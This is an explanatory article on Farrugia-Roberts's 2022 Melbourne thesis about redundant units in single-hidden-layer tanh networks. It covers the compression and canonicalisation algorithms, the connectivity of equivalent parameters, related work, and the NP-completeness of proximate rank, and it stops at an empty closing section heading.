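# Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks: Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's 2022 Melbourne thesis

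## The thesis, its network and its redundant units

*Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* is a 2022 master's thesis in computing by Matthew Farrugia-Roberts at the University of Melbourne. It is about redundancy in artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small components, called units, and its adjustable numbers (the weights and biases) determine which function it is. Training adjusts those numbers until the function fits some data. Different values of these numbers can give exactly the same function, sometimes because the network has more units than the function requires, meaning that a smaller network would give the same output for every input.

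The neural networks people use in practice are large enough to memorise randomly labelled data, yet after training on real data they tend to compute functions that a smaller network can imitate closely. Engineers routinely use this to compress networks by deleting units, storing the weights at lower precision, or training a small network to copy a large one, and they accept small changes in the outputs. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proposes studying the idealised case in which the outputs do not change at all, where proofs are possible. This case is also relevant to approximate compression, because a network whose weights lie very near those of an exactly compressible one computes a similar function.

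The mathematician Daniel Murfet, whom Farrugia-Roberts thanks for feedback on the research, lists the thesis under October 2022 on his website, The Rising Sea. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) cites it as December 2022. Most of its known content also appeared in two papers. Section 5 of the thesis contains the first three of the four main results of *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, which Farrugia-Roberts presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Sections 4 and 6 contain the contributions of the *Proximity* paper. *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, repeats the compression results from *Proximity*. Farrugia-Roberts went on to work as a research associate at Timaeus, a research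 organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford in 2024.

### The network

The architecture is small. One number x goes in, one number comes out, and between them sits a single layer of h hidden units. Each unit applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The whole network computes

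f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to h. Unit i multiplies the input by an incoming weight bᵢ, adds a bias cᵢ and applies tanh, and the network then multiplies the result by an outgoing weight aᵢ. On a graph, bᵢ controls how steep the S is, cᵢ helps to place it along the axis, and aᵢ sets its height. The output bias d shifts the total up or down.

A network with h hidden units has 3h + 1 weights and biases. Farrugia-Roberts treats these numbers as a single point, called a "parameter", in a space of 3h + 1 dimensions. A network with four hidden units, for example, corresponds to a point in 13-dimensional space. The results extend to networks with several inputs and outputs, where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights become vectors.

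Farrugia-Roberts acknowledges in the NeurIPS paper that nobody would build a modern AI system with this architecture. It is useful to study because its redundancies can be analysed completely, and because much larger networks still use layers of the same general form.

Two parameters are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every real number x, not just for the inputs in a training set. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that for tanh networks it is enough to check any interval, however short, because tanh is analytic and two analytic functions that coincide on an interval coincide everywhere.

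Exchange and negation always turn a parameter into an equivalent one. Exchanging two units swaps their triples (a, b, c), which leaves the network's output unchanged because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Negating a unit flips the sign of all three of its numbers, and the sign changes inside and in front of the tanh cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With h units there are h! orderings and 2ʰ choices of sign, so four units have 24 × 16 = 384 combinations. If no unit is redundant, these give 384 different equivalent parameters, and Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network of the same size has no others. A parameter with a redundant unit has infinitely many equivalents.

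### Four ways for a unit to be redundant

Farrugia-Roberts takes the definition of redundancy from Sussmann. A parameter is reducible if it meets at least one of four conditions, and each condition comes with a procedure for removing a unit without changing the function.

- (i) aᵢ = 0 for some unit i. The network multiplies the unit's output by zero, so deleting the unit makes no difference.
- (ii) bᵢ = 0 for some unit i. The input no longer affects the unit, which contributes the constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ). Add that constant to d and delete the unit.
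- (iii) (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) for two different units i and j. Both units trace the same curve, perhaps at different heights. Keep unit j, give it the outgoing weight aⱼ + aᵢ, and delete unit i.
- (iv) (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (−bⱼ, −cⱼ) for two different units i and j. One curve is the other turned upside down, because tanh is odd. Keep unit j with the outgoing weight aⱼ − aᵢ, and delete unit i.

So every reducible parameter is compressible, meaning that some network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Sussmann also proved the converse, which is harder. If a parameter meets none of the four conditions, no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, even one whose units are quite different. In this architecture, a parameter is therefore compressible exactly when it is reducible.

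Bioli and colleagues derive the result from a fact about linear independence. If a collection of tanh curves has nonzero incoming weights, and no two curves have the same incoming weight and bias up to a shared change of sign, then the curves and the constant function are linearly independent, meaning that a linear combination of them is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero. Now suppose that an irreducible network computed the same function as some network with fewer units. After any redundant units are removed from the smaller network, the difference between the two networks is still zero everywhere. If a unit of the larger network had no counterpart in the smaller one, its curve would remain in the difference with a nonzero coefficient, contradicting linear independence. Every unit of the larger network therefore has a counterpart, and no two of them can share one, since they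 would then satisfy condition (iii) or (iv). The smaller network must therefore have at least as many units as the larger, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is useful because it lets anyone establish that a network is as small as possible by checking irreducibility, which requires only that network's weights. A direct proof would have to rule out every smaller network, and there are infinitely many. Dinh and Ho (2020) point out this contrast in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*.

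Conditions (i) to (iii) describe units with zero, constant or proportional output, which are redundant in a feed-forward layer of any network, whatever activation function it uses. Condition (iv) depends on tanh being odd, though other activation functions may have symmetries that create similar redundancy. A network with many layers may be compressible even if it meets none of the four conditions, because redundancy can also come from the way layers interact. In 2023, Farrugia-Roberts wrote that nobody had catalogued these additional forms of redundancy.

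### Rank and the compression algorithm

Farrugia-Roberts defines the rank of a parameter as the smallest number of hidden units that can compute its function. The term comes from linear algebra. If the hidden units were linear and had no biases, the network would compute a linear map, and this smallest number would be the map's ordinary rank. The rank of a linear map can't exceed its number of inputs or outputs, so a map with one of each has rank at most 1. A tanh network with one input and one output can have rank 1,000, provided it has 1,000 hidden units and none is redundant.

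The rank is easy to compute. A short three-stage algorithm finds the smallest equivalent network, and the rank is the number of units in that network.

1. Remove every unit with incoming weight zero, and add the constants aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) to the output bias.
2. Negate any remaining unit whose incoming weight is negative, so that all incoming weights are positive. Conditions (iii) and (iv) now amount to the same thing. Group the units that have identical incoming weight and bias, and replace each group by a single unit whose outgoing weight is the group's total.
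3. Remove every merged unit whose outgoing weight is zero.

Take a network with four hidden units and d = 0, and write each unit as (a, b, c):

| Unit | a | b | c | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | merges with unit 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | negated, then merges with unit 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | becomes a constant |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | deleted in the last stage |

Stage 1 removes the third unit, whose incoming weight is zero, and raises the output bias from 0 to 5 tanh(0.5), about 2.31. In stage 2 the second unit becomes (−3, 2, 1) after negation. It now has the same incoming weight and bias as the first unit, and the two merge into (−2, 2, 1), since 1 − 3 = −2. The fourth unit has no partner and forms a group of its own. Its outgoing weight is zero, so stage 3 deletes it. What remains is

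f(x) = 2.31 − 2 tanh(2x + 1),

with the constant rounded. The rank is 1, and 4 numbers now do the work of the original 13.

The algorithm merges units before deleting those with zero outgoing weight, because merging can produce such units. For example, (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 1) both have nonzero outgoing weights but merge into (0, 2, 1), which would be left behind if deletion came first. If the network has no other units, its rank is 0 and its function is the constant d.

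Farrugia-Roberts proves the algorithm correct in two steps. First, each stage only rearranges the sum that defines f, so the function stays the same. Second, the final network meets none of the four conditions, because stage 1 leaves no zero incoming weights, stage 3 leaves no zero outgoing weights, and after stage 2 the units all differ in incoming weight or bias, with every incoming weight positive. By Sussmann's theorem, no smaller network can compute f. This guarantee distinguishes the method from earlier work on lossless compression. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2020 algorithm by Thiago Serra and colleagues for deeper networks of a different type. That algorithm preserves the function over some range of inputs but does not in general find the smallest network.

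The running time is O(h log h), so it grows only slightly faster than the number of units, h. The grouping in stage 2 is the only step that could be slow. Comparing every pair of units would take on the order of h² comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million units. Sorting the units by incoming weight and bias puts identical ones next to each other and takes roughly 20 million comparisons.

### A set of measure zero

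The algorithm merges two units only if their numbers match exactly, so a difference in the tenth decimal place prevents a merge. Conditions (i) and (ii) each set one coordinate of the parameter to zero, which confines it to a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Conditions (iii) and (iv) each impose two equations, so their slices have two dimensions fewer. Counting every unit and every pair, a network with h units has h(h + 1) such slices, or 20 for the four-unit network above. A finite number of lower-dimensional slices has no volume in the full space, just as a few lines on a sheet of paper have no area. The reducible parameters therefore have measure zero, and the chance of getting one by drawing all the weights and biases at random from a bell curve is zero.

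Farrugia-Roberts argues that training can lead to reducible parameters even though random sampling would never hit them. Earlier characterisations of functional equivalence left these parameters out, and an obvious objection to studying them is that they never arise in practice. Farrugia-Roberts replies that learning exerts "non-random selection pressure". Training starts at a random point but moves towards particular places, much as a marble dropped anywhere into a bowl settles at the single point at the bottom. On this view, reducible parameters are also plausible places for training to head because they fit the data with fewer working units than the network has available.

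This seems right as a reply to the charge of irrelevance by definition, but it supports only the claim that training could reach reducible parameters, not that it does. Dinh and Ho provide a partial example. They fit tanh networks with a penalty on the weights attached to each input variable, and they prove that, given enough data, the method sets the weights of irrelevant inputs to exactly zero with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Weight lists with those exact zeros also form a set of measure zero, so fitting a network to data can land on such a set. But Dinh and Ho designed their penalty to produce zeros, and these zeros remove inputs without necessarily making any hidden unit redundant. Their proof also assumes that the network that generated the data is irreducible. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and experiments are needed to find out whether it similarly tends towards redundant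 hidden units.

A second reply does not require training to reach the set. Bioli and colleagues, whose own theorems concern only irreducible networks, note that the reducible parameters can affect the course of training despite having measure zero. A parameter close to a reducible one computes nearly the same function as a smaller network, so the set may affect training runs that only pass near it.

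## Proofs about all the parameters that compute one function

An irreducible parameter has finitely many equivalents, and these are isolated points because any small enough change to the weights changes the function. A reducible parameter has a redundant unit, which leaves some of the weights free to vary, so its equivalents form continuous families. Farrugia-Roberts works out exactly what these families are and how they fit together.

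### A standard form for every parameter

The description starts from a canonicalisation algorithm, which turns all equivalent parameters of width h into the same parameter, their canonical form. It resembles the compression algorithm, but it blanks redundant units instead of deleting them, so the network keeps all h units.

1. Reduce. While some unit meets one of the four reducibility conditions, transfer its contribution (if any) to another unit or to the output bias, and set all three of its numbers to zero. The result is a blank unit.
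2. Negate every remaining unit whose incoming weight is negative.
3. Sort the units by decreasing incoming weight, and break ties by decreasing bias. Blank units go last.

The four-unit network compressed earlier becomes (−2, 2, 1) followed by three blank units, with an output bias of about 2.31.

The proof that equivalent parameters end up identical relies on Sussmann's theorem. After the reduction, the units that are not blank form an irreducible network. Two equivalent parameters therefore yield two equivalent irreducible networks, which can differ only in the order and signs of their units. Negating and sorting the units removes those differences. Canonicalising two networks of the same width and comparing the results is thus enough to tell whether they compute the same function.

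Stefan Rüger and Arnfried Ossen published a canonicalisation algorithm in 1997 that negates units until their biases are positive and then sorts them by bias. It has no reduction stage, so it doesn't change a network with units (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1) or one with units (2, 2, 1) and (0, 5, 3), although both compute 2 tanh(2x + 1).

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that canonical forms could also give a better measure of the distance between two networks, one that ignores the order of the units. But units merge only when they match exactly, so two networks with almost the same weights can have canonical forms that are far apart.

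### Running the algorithm backwards

To find all the parameters with a given canonical form, Farrugia-Roberts asks what could have happened to each unit on the way there. Suppose the canonical form has r working units (αⱼ, βⱼ, γⱼ) and output bias δ. A "canonicalisation trace" records a sign for every original unit, and also where its contribution went. Each possible destination imposes equations on the original weights:

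- Units absorbed into the output bias have incoming weight zero, and d + Σ aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) = δ, where the sum runs over these units.
- Units merged into working unit j all have incoming weight βⱼ and bias γⱼ after any negation, and their outgoing weights then add up to αⱼ.
- Units that cancelled out share an incoming weight and bias after any negation, and their outgoing weights then add up to zero. The shared incoming weight and bias can be any numbers. A group of this kind may consist of a single unit, whose outgoing weight must then be zero.

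The parameters that satisfy all the equations for one trace form a fairly simple set. By Theorem 5.2 in the NeurIPS paper, the functional equivalence class is the union of these sets over all possible traces. One half of the proof regroups the sum that defines f to show that any parameter satisfying the equations computes the right function. For the other half, running the algorithm on any equivalent parameter produces the canonical form, and the trace of that run supplies equations that the parameter satisfies.

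If the parameter is irreducible, then r = h and each original unit must become its own working unit. Only the order and signs of the units can then vary, so the theorem recovers Sussmann's finite list.

### Every parameter that computes 2 tanh(x)

With one hidden unit, exactly two parameters compute f(x) = 2 tanh(x). The unit is either (2, 1, 0) or (−2, −1, 0), and d = 0 in both cases. Every continuous path between them changes the function.

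With two hidden units, the parameter is a point in seven-dimensional space, and the class consists of twelve pieces:

| Pieces | Equations | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planes | One unit is (2, 1, 0) or (−2, −1, 0). The spare unit has a = 0, and d = 0. | b and c of the spare unit |
| 4 curved surfaces | One unit is (2, 1, 0) or (−2, −1, 0). The spare unit has b = 0, and d = −a tanh(c). | a and c of the spare unit |
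| 4 lines | Each unit has (b, c) equal to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). After negation, the outgoing weights add up to 2, and d = 0. | how the units share the total of 2 |

On the planes, the spare unit has no output. On the curved surfaces it adds a constant, which the output bias takes away again. On the lines there is no spare unit, because the two units split the work. There are four planes because either unit can do the work, with either sign, and the same goes for the curved surfaces. The four lines correspond to the four ways of choosing a sign for each unit. (There are 20 traces, but the sign of a spare unit makes no difference, so several traces give the same piece.)

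Each curved surface meets only one other piece, a plane, along the line where the spare unit has a = 0 and b = 0. Each plane also meets two of the four lines, at the points where the spare unit has (b, c) = (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each line meets one plane on which unit 1 computes the function and one on which unit 2 does. The planes and lines therefore form a closed ring. It runs from the plane where unit 1 is (2, 1, 0) to the one where unit 2 is (2, 1, 0), then to the one where unit 1 is (−2, −1, 0), then to the one where unit 2 is (−2, −1, 0), and back to the start. Adding one spare unit is therefore enough to connect the two parameters that were isolated in the smaller network.

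### Moving a unit into a blank one

Farrugia-Roberts proves that, for every reducible parameter, a path of finitely many straight segments joins any two of its equivalents, and the function stays the same along the path. The proof relies mainly on two simple facts. If only the outgoing weights and the output bias change, the output changes linearly, so when both ends of a segment compute the same function, every point between them does too. And if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can change without affecting the function.

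Three segments are enough to move a working unit into a blank one. In the two-unit example, with d = 0 throughout, the move looks like this:

| Stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After segment 1: unit 2 copies the incoming weight and bias | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Halfway along segment 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| After segment 2: the outgoing weight has moved across | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
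| After segment 3: unit 1 becomes blank | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

The path crosses one of the planes, follows a line to another plane, and crosses that.

The general proof connects every reducible parameter to its canonical form. Each reduction step takes one or two segments, and reduction always leaves at least one blank unit, which serves as temporary storage. Negating a unit means moving it into the blank unit and back with its signs flipped, which takes six segments. Swapping two working units means moving the first into storage, the second into the first one's place, and the first from storage into the second one's place, which takes nine segments. Repeated swaps produce any order. Equivalent parameters have the same canonical form, so a path through it connects any two of them. An irreducible parameter has no blank unit to use as storage, so the construction doesn't work for it.

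### At most seven segments

A path through the canonical form can be very long if the network has many units to swap. Farrugia-Roberts also proves that seven segments are always enough when the rank is at most half the number of hidden units, whether the network has two units or two million. In that case there are at least as many redundant units as working ones, so all the exchanges can happen in parallel:

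1. Shift the outgoing weights and output bias so that the redundant units contribute nothing.
2. Copy the incoming weights and biases of working units into idle ones, wherever a working unit occupies a place that the destination needs.
3. Move the outgoing weights to the copies.
4. Give the units in the places now free the incoming weights and biases that the working units have in the reduced form of the destination.
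5. Move the outgoing weights to those units.
6. Give the idle units their final incoming weights and biases.
7. Shift the outgoing weights and output bias to their final values.

In the two-unit example the rank is 1, half the width, and some pairs of parameters need all seven segments. For instance, unit 1 could be (2, 1, 0) in one parameter and (−2, −1, 0) in the other, while unit 2 is constant in both, with b = 0 and a ≠ 0. Both parameters then lie on curved surfaces, and the only straight route off such a surface keeps c fixed while a goes to zero. The path then has to cross a plane, follow a line, cross a second plane, follow another line, cross a third plane and move onto the other surface. So no bound lower than seven could hold for all networks of this kind.

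With fewer redundant units, the exchanges have to happen one after another and the path may need more segments, though the paper leaves open how many. The bound may be later than the thesis, since it is the only main result of the paper that Farrugia-Roberts does not credit to the thesis.

### Earlier work on adding units

Other researchers had already found much of this from the opposite direction, by asking how to enlarge a network without changing its function. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari studied adding one hidden unit to a network with one output. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to deeper networks and other activation functions. Farrugia-Roberts points out that when exactly one unit is redundant, there are essentially three kinds of trace, which match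 the three ways of adding a unit in this earlier work: give the new unit no output, make it constant, or split an existing unit in two. These three kinds of trace are the planes, curved surfaces and lines in the example.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, allowed any number of extra units. They proved that the set of parameters is connected, also by moving units through three straight segments, and counted its pieces. Their setting has no negation and no constant units, so a one-unit function in a two-unit network gives three pieces instead of twelve. A three-unit function in a four-unit network gives 60. In a deeper network, adding one unit to each hidden layer is enough to connect minima that were isolated reorderings of one another.

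*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), describes that last result as one about tanh networks. This isn't quite right, because Şimşek and colleagues assume that the smallest network has a single best parameter up to reordering, and in a tanh network negating a unit always gives another best parameter. Their theorem that no other zero-loss parameters exist also requires an activation function that is nonzero at zero, which rules out tanh. Farrugia-Roberts therefore extends the existing basic picture of connected pieces to a complete account for tanh, including negation and constant units, and adds the canonicalisation algorithm and the seven-segment bound.

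Şimşek and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether training reaches reducible parameters. They generated data from a "teacher" network with 4 hidden units and trained 50 "student" networks with 10 hidden units each, using an activation function that their theorem covers. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the students' 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. These groups included 34 single units with no output and 54 units in cancelling pairs.

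So ordinary training can reach reducible parameters, at least to numerical precision, without a penalty designed to produce zeros. But the teacher guaranteed that a 4-unit network could fit the data perfectly, and real data seldom come with such a guarantee. When it holds, the theorem implies that any 10-unit student that fits the data perfectly must have reducible parameters.

### Equal loss and equal functions

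Equivalent parameters have the same loss on every dataset, so the loss is constant along each path in these proofs. If a reducible parameter fits the data well, so do all of its equivalents, which form a connected set.

Training can stop at one parameter but continue from another that computes the same function and so has the same loss. Suppose a one-unit network has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, but it still makes errors. Adding a second unit with zero outgoing weight leaves the loss unchanged. Raising that weight might reduce the errors, however, in which case the gradient is no longer zero and training can continue. If the existing unit is instead split in two, Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the enlarged network is still at a stationary point, provided the split shares out the outgoing weights in proportion. For networks with several outputs, they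 also show that, under certain conditions, splitting a unit turns a minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall. At zero loss, training stops at all equivalent parameters, because the loss cannot fall further.

Perfect solutions can be hard to find even when they form a connected set. Şimşek and colleagues trained students with 5 hidden units on data from a 4-unit teacher, and only a fraction of 50 random starting points led to a perfect fit. Students with 45 hidden units found one consistently.

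The connectivity theorem cannot by itself explain why curves of low loss join practical networks trained independently of each other, a well-known finding that Timur Garipov and colleagues, among others, reported in 2018. The theorem covers parameters that compute the same function, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that the networks along Garipov's curves compute different functions. Zhao and colleagues offer continuous symmetries as a theoretical explanation for the curves, which works when a continuous symmetry carries one solution to the other. If that symmetry preserves the function, the two networks must be equivalent.

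A closer relative may be a 2019 result by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, which Şimşek and colleagues describe. It shows that piecewise linear paths of low loss connect networks that can lose half of their units without a significant increase in loss. This condition resembles the half-width condition in the seven-segment theorem, but the function can change along these paths.

### Two extensions from 2026

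Bioli and colleagues study the functions rather than the parameters that compute them. In November 2026 they proved that the functions of irreducible tanh networks with h hidden units form a smooth manifold, a set that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. For one input and one output, its dimension is 3h + 1, the same as the number of weights and biases. The hardest step was to show that if a sequence of networks of this width approaches an irreducible network's function, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. This fails for reducible networks. In the 2 tanh(x) example, a spare unit with zero outgoing weight can have an arbitrarily large incoming weight without changing the function.

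With one input and one output, the manifold has h + 1 separate components. (Bioli and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to work out this part.) The components differ in the number of units whose incoming and outgoing weights have the same sign. For h = 1, the two components are the rising curves and the falling curves, and a rising curve cannot turn into a falling one without first becoming flat. Networks with several inputs or outputs have a single component, because a vector of weights can turn to the opposite direction without passing through zero.

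In a network with one input and one output, every continuous path of parameters from one component to another must therefore pass through a reducible parameter, even though the reducible parameters have measure zero. Training moves in discrete steps and could jump across, but if the steps were small, it would still have to pass close to a reducible parameter.

The other extension is to deeper networks. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (May 2026), Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar study networks with two hidden layers and the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so continuous families of equivalent parameters are normal. The interesting question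 is whether there are equivalent parameters beyond those produced by rescaling and reordering units.

Some different parameters compute the same function because a later layer discards part of what an earlier layer computes. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner unit bends at x = 0, but the outer unit outputs zero there, so the bend doesn't appear in the output. The inner bias can therefore change by any t ≥ −1 if the outer bias changes by −t, since ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t) is still ReLU(x − 1).

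For networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the equivalents of a generic parameter, meaning one without accidental alignments among its weights. Whether extra equivalents exist depends only on the signs of the weights and biases in the second hidden layer. The parameters with extra equivalents occupy a positive share of the parameter space, unlike the reducible parameters of a tanh network. This share shrinks quickly with width, and the paper bounds it between roughly 0.5% and 1% when both hidden layers have 10 units.

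With one more ReLU layer, checking each pair of adjacent layers can miss redundancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three successive layers that have extra equivalents when taken together, even though layers 1 and 2 have none as a pair, and nor do layers 2 and 3. This is possible because the first layer restricts which values reach the later ones, so a change to the later layers may affect only values that never reach them. Farrugia-Roberts expected the canonicalisation algorithm to work partially in deeper networks, with further steps for the redundancy it misses. For ReLU networks, at least, some of those steps must examine more than two layers at once.

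## Nearly redundant units: a hardness proof and tests on trained networks

The exact compression algorithm misses units that are almost redundant, so Farrugia-Roberts also studies parameters that are close to reducible ones. Sorting the units is enough to find a network's rank, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the lowest rank in the neighbourhood of every network.

### Proximate rank

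Suppose that every weight and bias may change by at most some small amount ε. The proximate rank of a parameter w is the lowest rank that such changes can reach:

prank(w, ε) = min { rank(u) : every coordinate of u is within ε of the same coordinate of w }.

If ε is small enough, the proximate rank equals the ordinary rank. It never rises as ε grows, and it is 0 once ε is at least as large as the largest weight or bias in absolute value, because every weight and bias can then move to zero. A low proximate rank is therefore informative only when ε is small compared with the weights.

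The parameters of rank r or less form a finite union of flat subspaces, one for each way of removing enough units. Measuring the distance to one subspace is easy, but a large network has far too many of them to check, because its units can form groups in so many ways. Farrugia-Roberts gives a greedy algorithm instead, which relaxes each stage of the exact one:

1. Drop every unit whose incoming weight is within ε of zero.
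2. Negate the remaining units where necessary to make their incoming weights positive, then go through them in order. A unit joins an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are both within ε of those of the group's founder. Otherwise it founds a new group.
3. Add up the outgoing weights in each group. Drop a group of m units if its total is within mε of zero, and count the groups that remain.

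Each of these steps corresponds to changes of at most ε, so the final count is the rank of some parameter within ε of the original. The proximate rank can't be higher than that count, but it can be lower. Take three units with outgoing weight 1, bias 0 and incoming weights 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and let ε = 0.1. If the algorithm processes them in that order, the unit at 1.2 is too far from the unit at 1.0 that started the first group, so it starts a second. Moving all three to 1.1 would have merged them into one unit. The algorithm is fast, taking on the order of h² steps at worst, but its answer can depend on the order of the units.

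The bound can also be loose when there is nothing to choose about the grouping. An example from the paper, with ε = 0.1, uses two parameters that both compute 0.2 tanh(0.2x), with output bias 0:

| Parameter | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Proximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| w′ | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

Changes of 0.1 can turn w into a network with units (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0). These units cancel, so the network outputs zero everywhere and has rank 0. In w′, changes of that size can't raise unit 1's incoming weight above 0.3 or lower unit 2's below 0.4, so the units can't merge. Unit 1 can't disappear on its own either, since its incoming and outgoing weights both stay at 0.1 or more.

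On w, the greedy algorithm returns 1. It first drops unit 2, which has no incoming weight, and then cannot remove unit 1 because its outgoing weight of 0.2 is too large. But unit 2 was useful, because unit 1 can lose only 0.1 of its outgoing weight and unit 2 can cancel the other 0.1.

Proximate rank therefore depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. Irreducible parameters that compute the same function do always have the same proximate rank, because exchanging and negating units preserves distances. The example also shows that when ε is half the size of the weights, a parameter within ε of w can compute a very different function, since the rank-0 neighbour of w computes only a constant.

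### From a logical formula to a set of weights

Farrugia-Roberts studies the yes-or-no problem of deciding whether, given w, ε and a number r, the proximate rank is at most r. The paper's main theorem is that this problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given suitable evidence, called a certificate. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

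The proof starts from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. It converts the formula into points in the plane that a certain number of equal-sized squares can cover if and only if the formula is satisfiable. It then converts the points into a neural network.

For the first conversion, Farrugia-Roberts uses formulas made of short clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry. Every variable occurs in two or three clauses, in exactly one of them with a "not", and lines joining the variables to their clauses can run across a page without crossing. Known methods turn any formula into one of this kind. The diagram then goes onto a square grid, and a small pattern of points replaces each occupied tile, with one extra point on the border between connected tiles. Each tile has a budget of two or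 three covering squares, which is just enough for the points inside it. Careful placement of the points makes the tiles behave like parts of a circuit:

- A variable's tile can also cover the border points leading to clauses where the variable appears plainly, or the one leading to the clause where it appears with a "not", but never both kinds. This choice stands for true or false.
- A tile along a connecting line can cover the border point at one end or the other. If its neighbour on the variable's side has covered the near one, it is free to cover the far one, and in this way the choice travels to the clause.
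- A clause's tile can cover all but one of its border points. A neighbour has to cover at least one, which is possible only if some variable makes the clause true.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a formula is converted into 68 points, and the problem is to decide whether 34 squares can cover them. Nimrod Megiddo and Kenneth Supowit proved an equivalent covering problem hard in 1984. Farrugia-Roberts's version is simpler because it starts from more restricted formulas.

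Converting the points into hidden units is much simpler. The squares have sides of length 2ε, parallel to the axes. The construction shifts all the points by the same amount so that every coordinate is at least 2ε, then creates one hidden unit for each point. The point's horizontal and vertical coordinates become the unit's incoming weight and bias, respectively. Every outgoing weight is 2ε, and the output bias is 0.

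Changes of at most ε cannot bring any incoming weight in this network to zero or make two units negatives of each other. They also cannot make outgoing weights cancel, because the outgoing weights of m units sum to 2mε and the changes can reduce that sum by at most mε. The only way left to reduce the number of units is to merge them. A group of units can merge exactly when their points fit inside one of the squares, and the square's centre gives their shared incoming weight and bias. The proximate rank is therefore at most r exactly when r squares cover all the points.

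A second proof shows that bounding the proximate rank is NP-complete even when grouping the units is easy. In a network without biases, the points lie on a line, so covering them only requires sorting them and placing intervals from left to right. The difficulty comes from outgoing weights, which can cancel. The proof starts from a version of the subset sum problem, which asks whether some but not all of a list of integers add up to zero.

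The paper's example uses the integers −3, −4, 1, −5 and 2. Farrugia-Roberts builds a network of 25 units in five clusters that are too far apart to merge. The incoming weights within a cluster are evenly spaced, and ε is 3/8, so four neighbouring units can merge but all five can't. Each cluster then needs at least two merged units, which makes ten in total. The outgoing weights in each cluster are the five integers multiplied by 5, starting from a different integer each time. To reach rank 9, the outgoing weights of some merged group must cancel. The permitted changes can shift a group's total by at most 4 × 3/8 = 1.5, and the total is a multiple of 5, so it must already be zero. Here −3 + 1 + 2 = 0, and in at least one cluster the order allows those three units to merge and the other two to merge with each other, so the proximate rank is at most 9.

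### A repair to the certificate

Both arguments show that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To be NP-complete, it must also belong to NP, and the printed proof of this has a gap. The certificate is a grouping of the units whose incoming weights are more than ε from zero. A computer checks that the units in each group lie within 2ε of one another after negation, and that at most r groups have outgoing weights too large to cancel. According to the paper, such a grouping exists exactly when the proximate rank is at most r.

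The parameter w in the table above is a counterexample. Its proximate rank is 0, so for r = 0 the answer is "yes". But the grouping can include only unit 1, and that unit's outgoing weight of 0.2 is too large to cancel alone, so no valid certificate exists. The greedy bound fails on w for the same reason.

The paper doesn't mention this problem, which is easy to fix by letting each unit with a near-zero incoming weight drop out or join a group with either sign. In the example, unit 2 joins unit 1. Their incoming weights differ by 0.2, which is exactly 2ε, and their total outgoing weight of 0.2 is now small enough for two units to cancel.

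This works in general. If a low-rank neighbour exists, running the exact compression algorithm on it gives a suitable grouping and the signs. Conversely, any grouping that passes the checks leads to a low-rank neighbour, found by moving the units of each group to the centre of the smallest rectangle containing them and spreading any cancellation evenly over their outgoing weights. An appendix to the paper already uses free signs of this kind to describe the set of low-rank parameters.

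The printed condition on outgoing weights also lacks an absolute value, so a lone unit with outgoing weight −5 would count as negligible. This looks like a slip, since the greedy algorithm has the absolute value in the corresponding place. The theorem still holds after both corrections, and the hardness half of the proof does not use the certificate.

### What the hardness result leaves open

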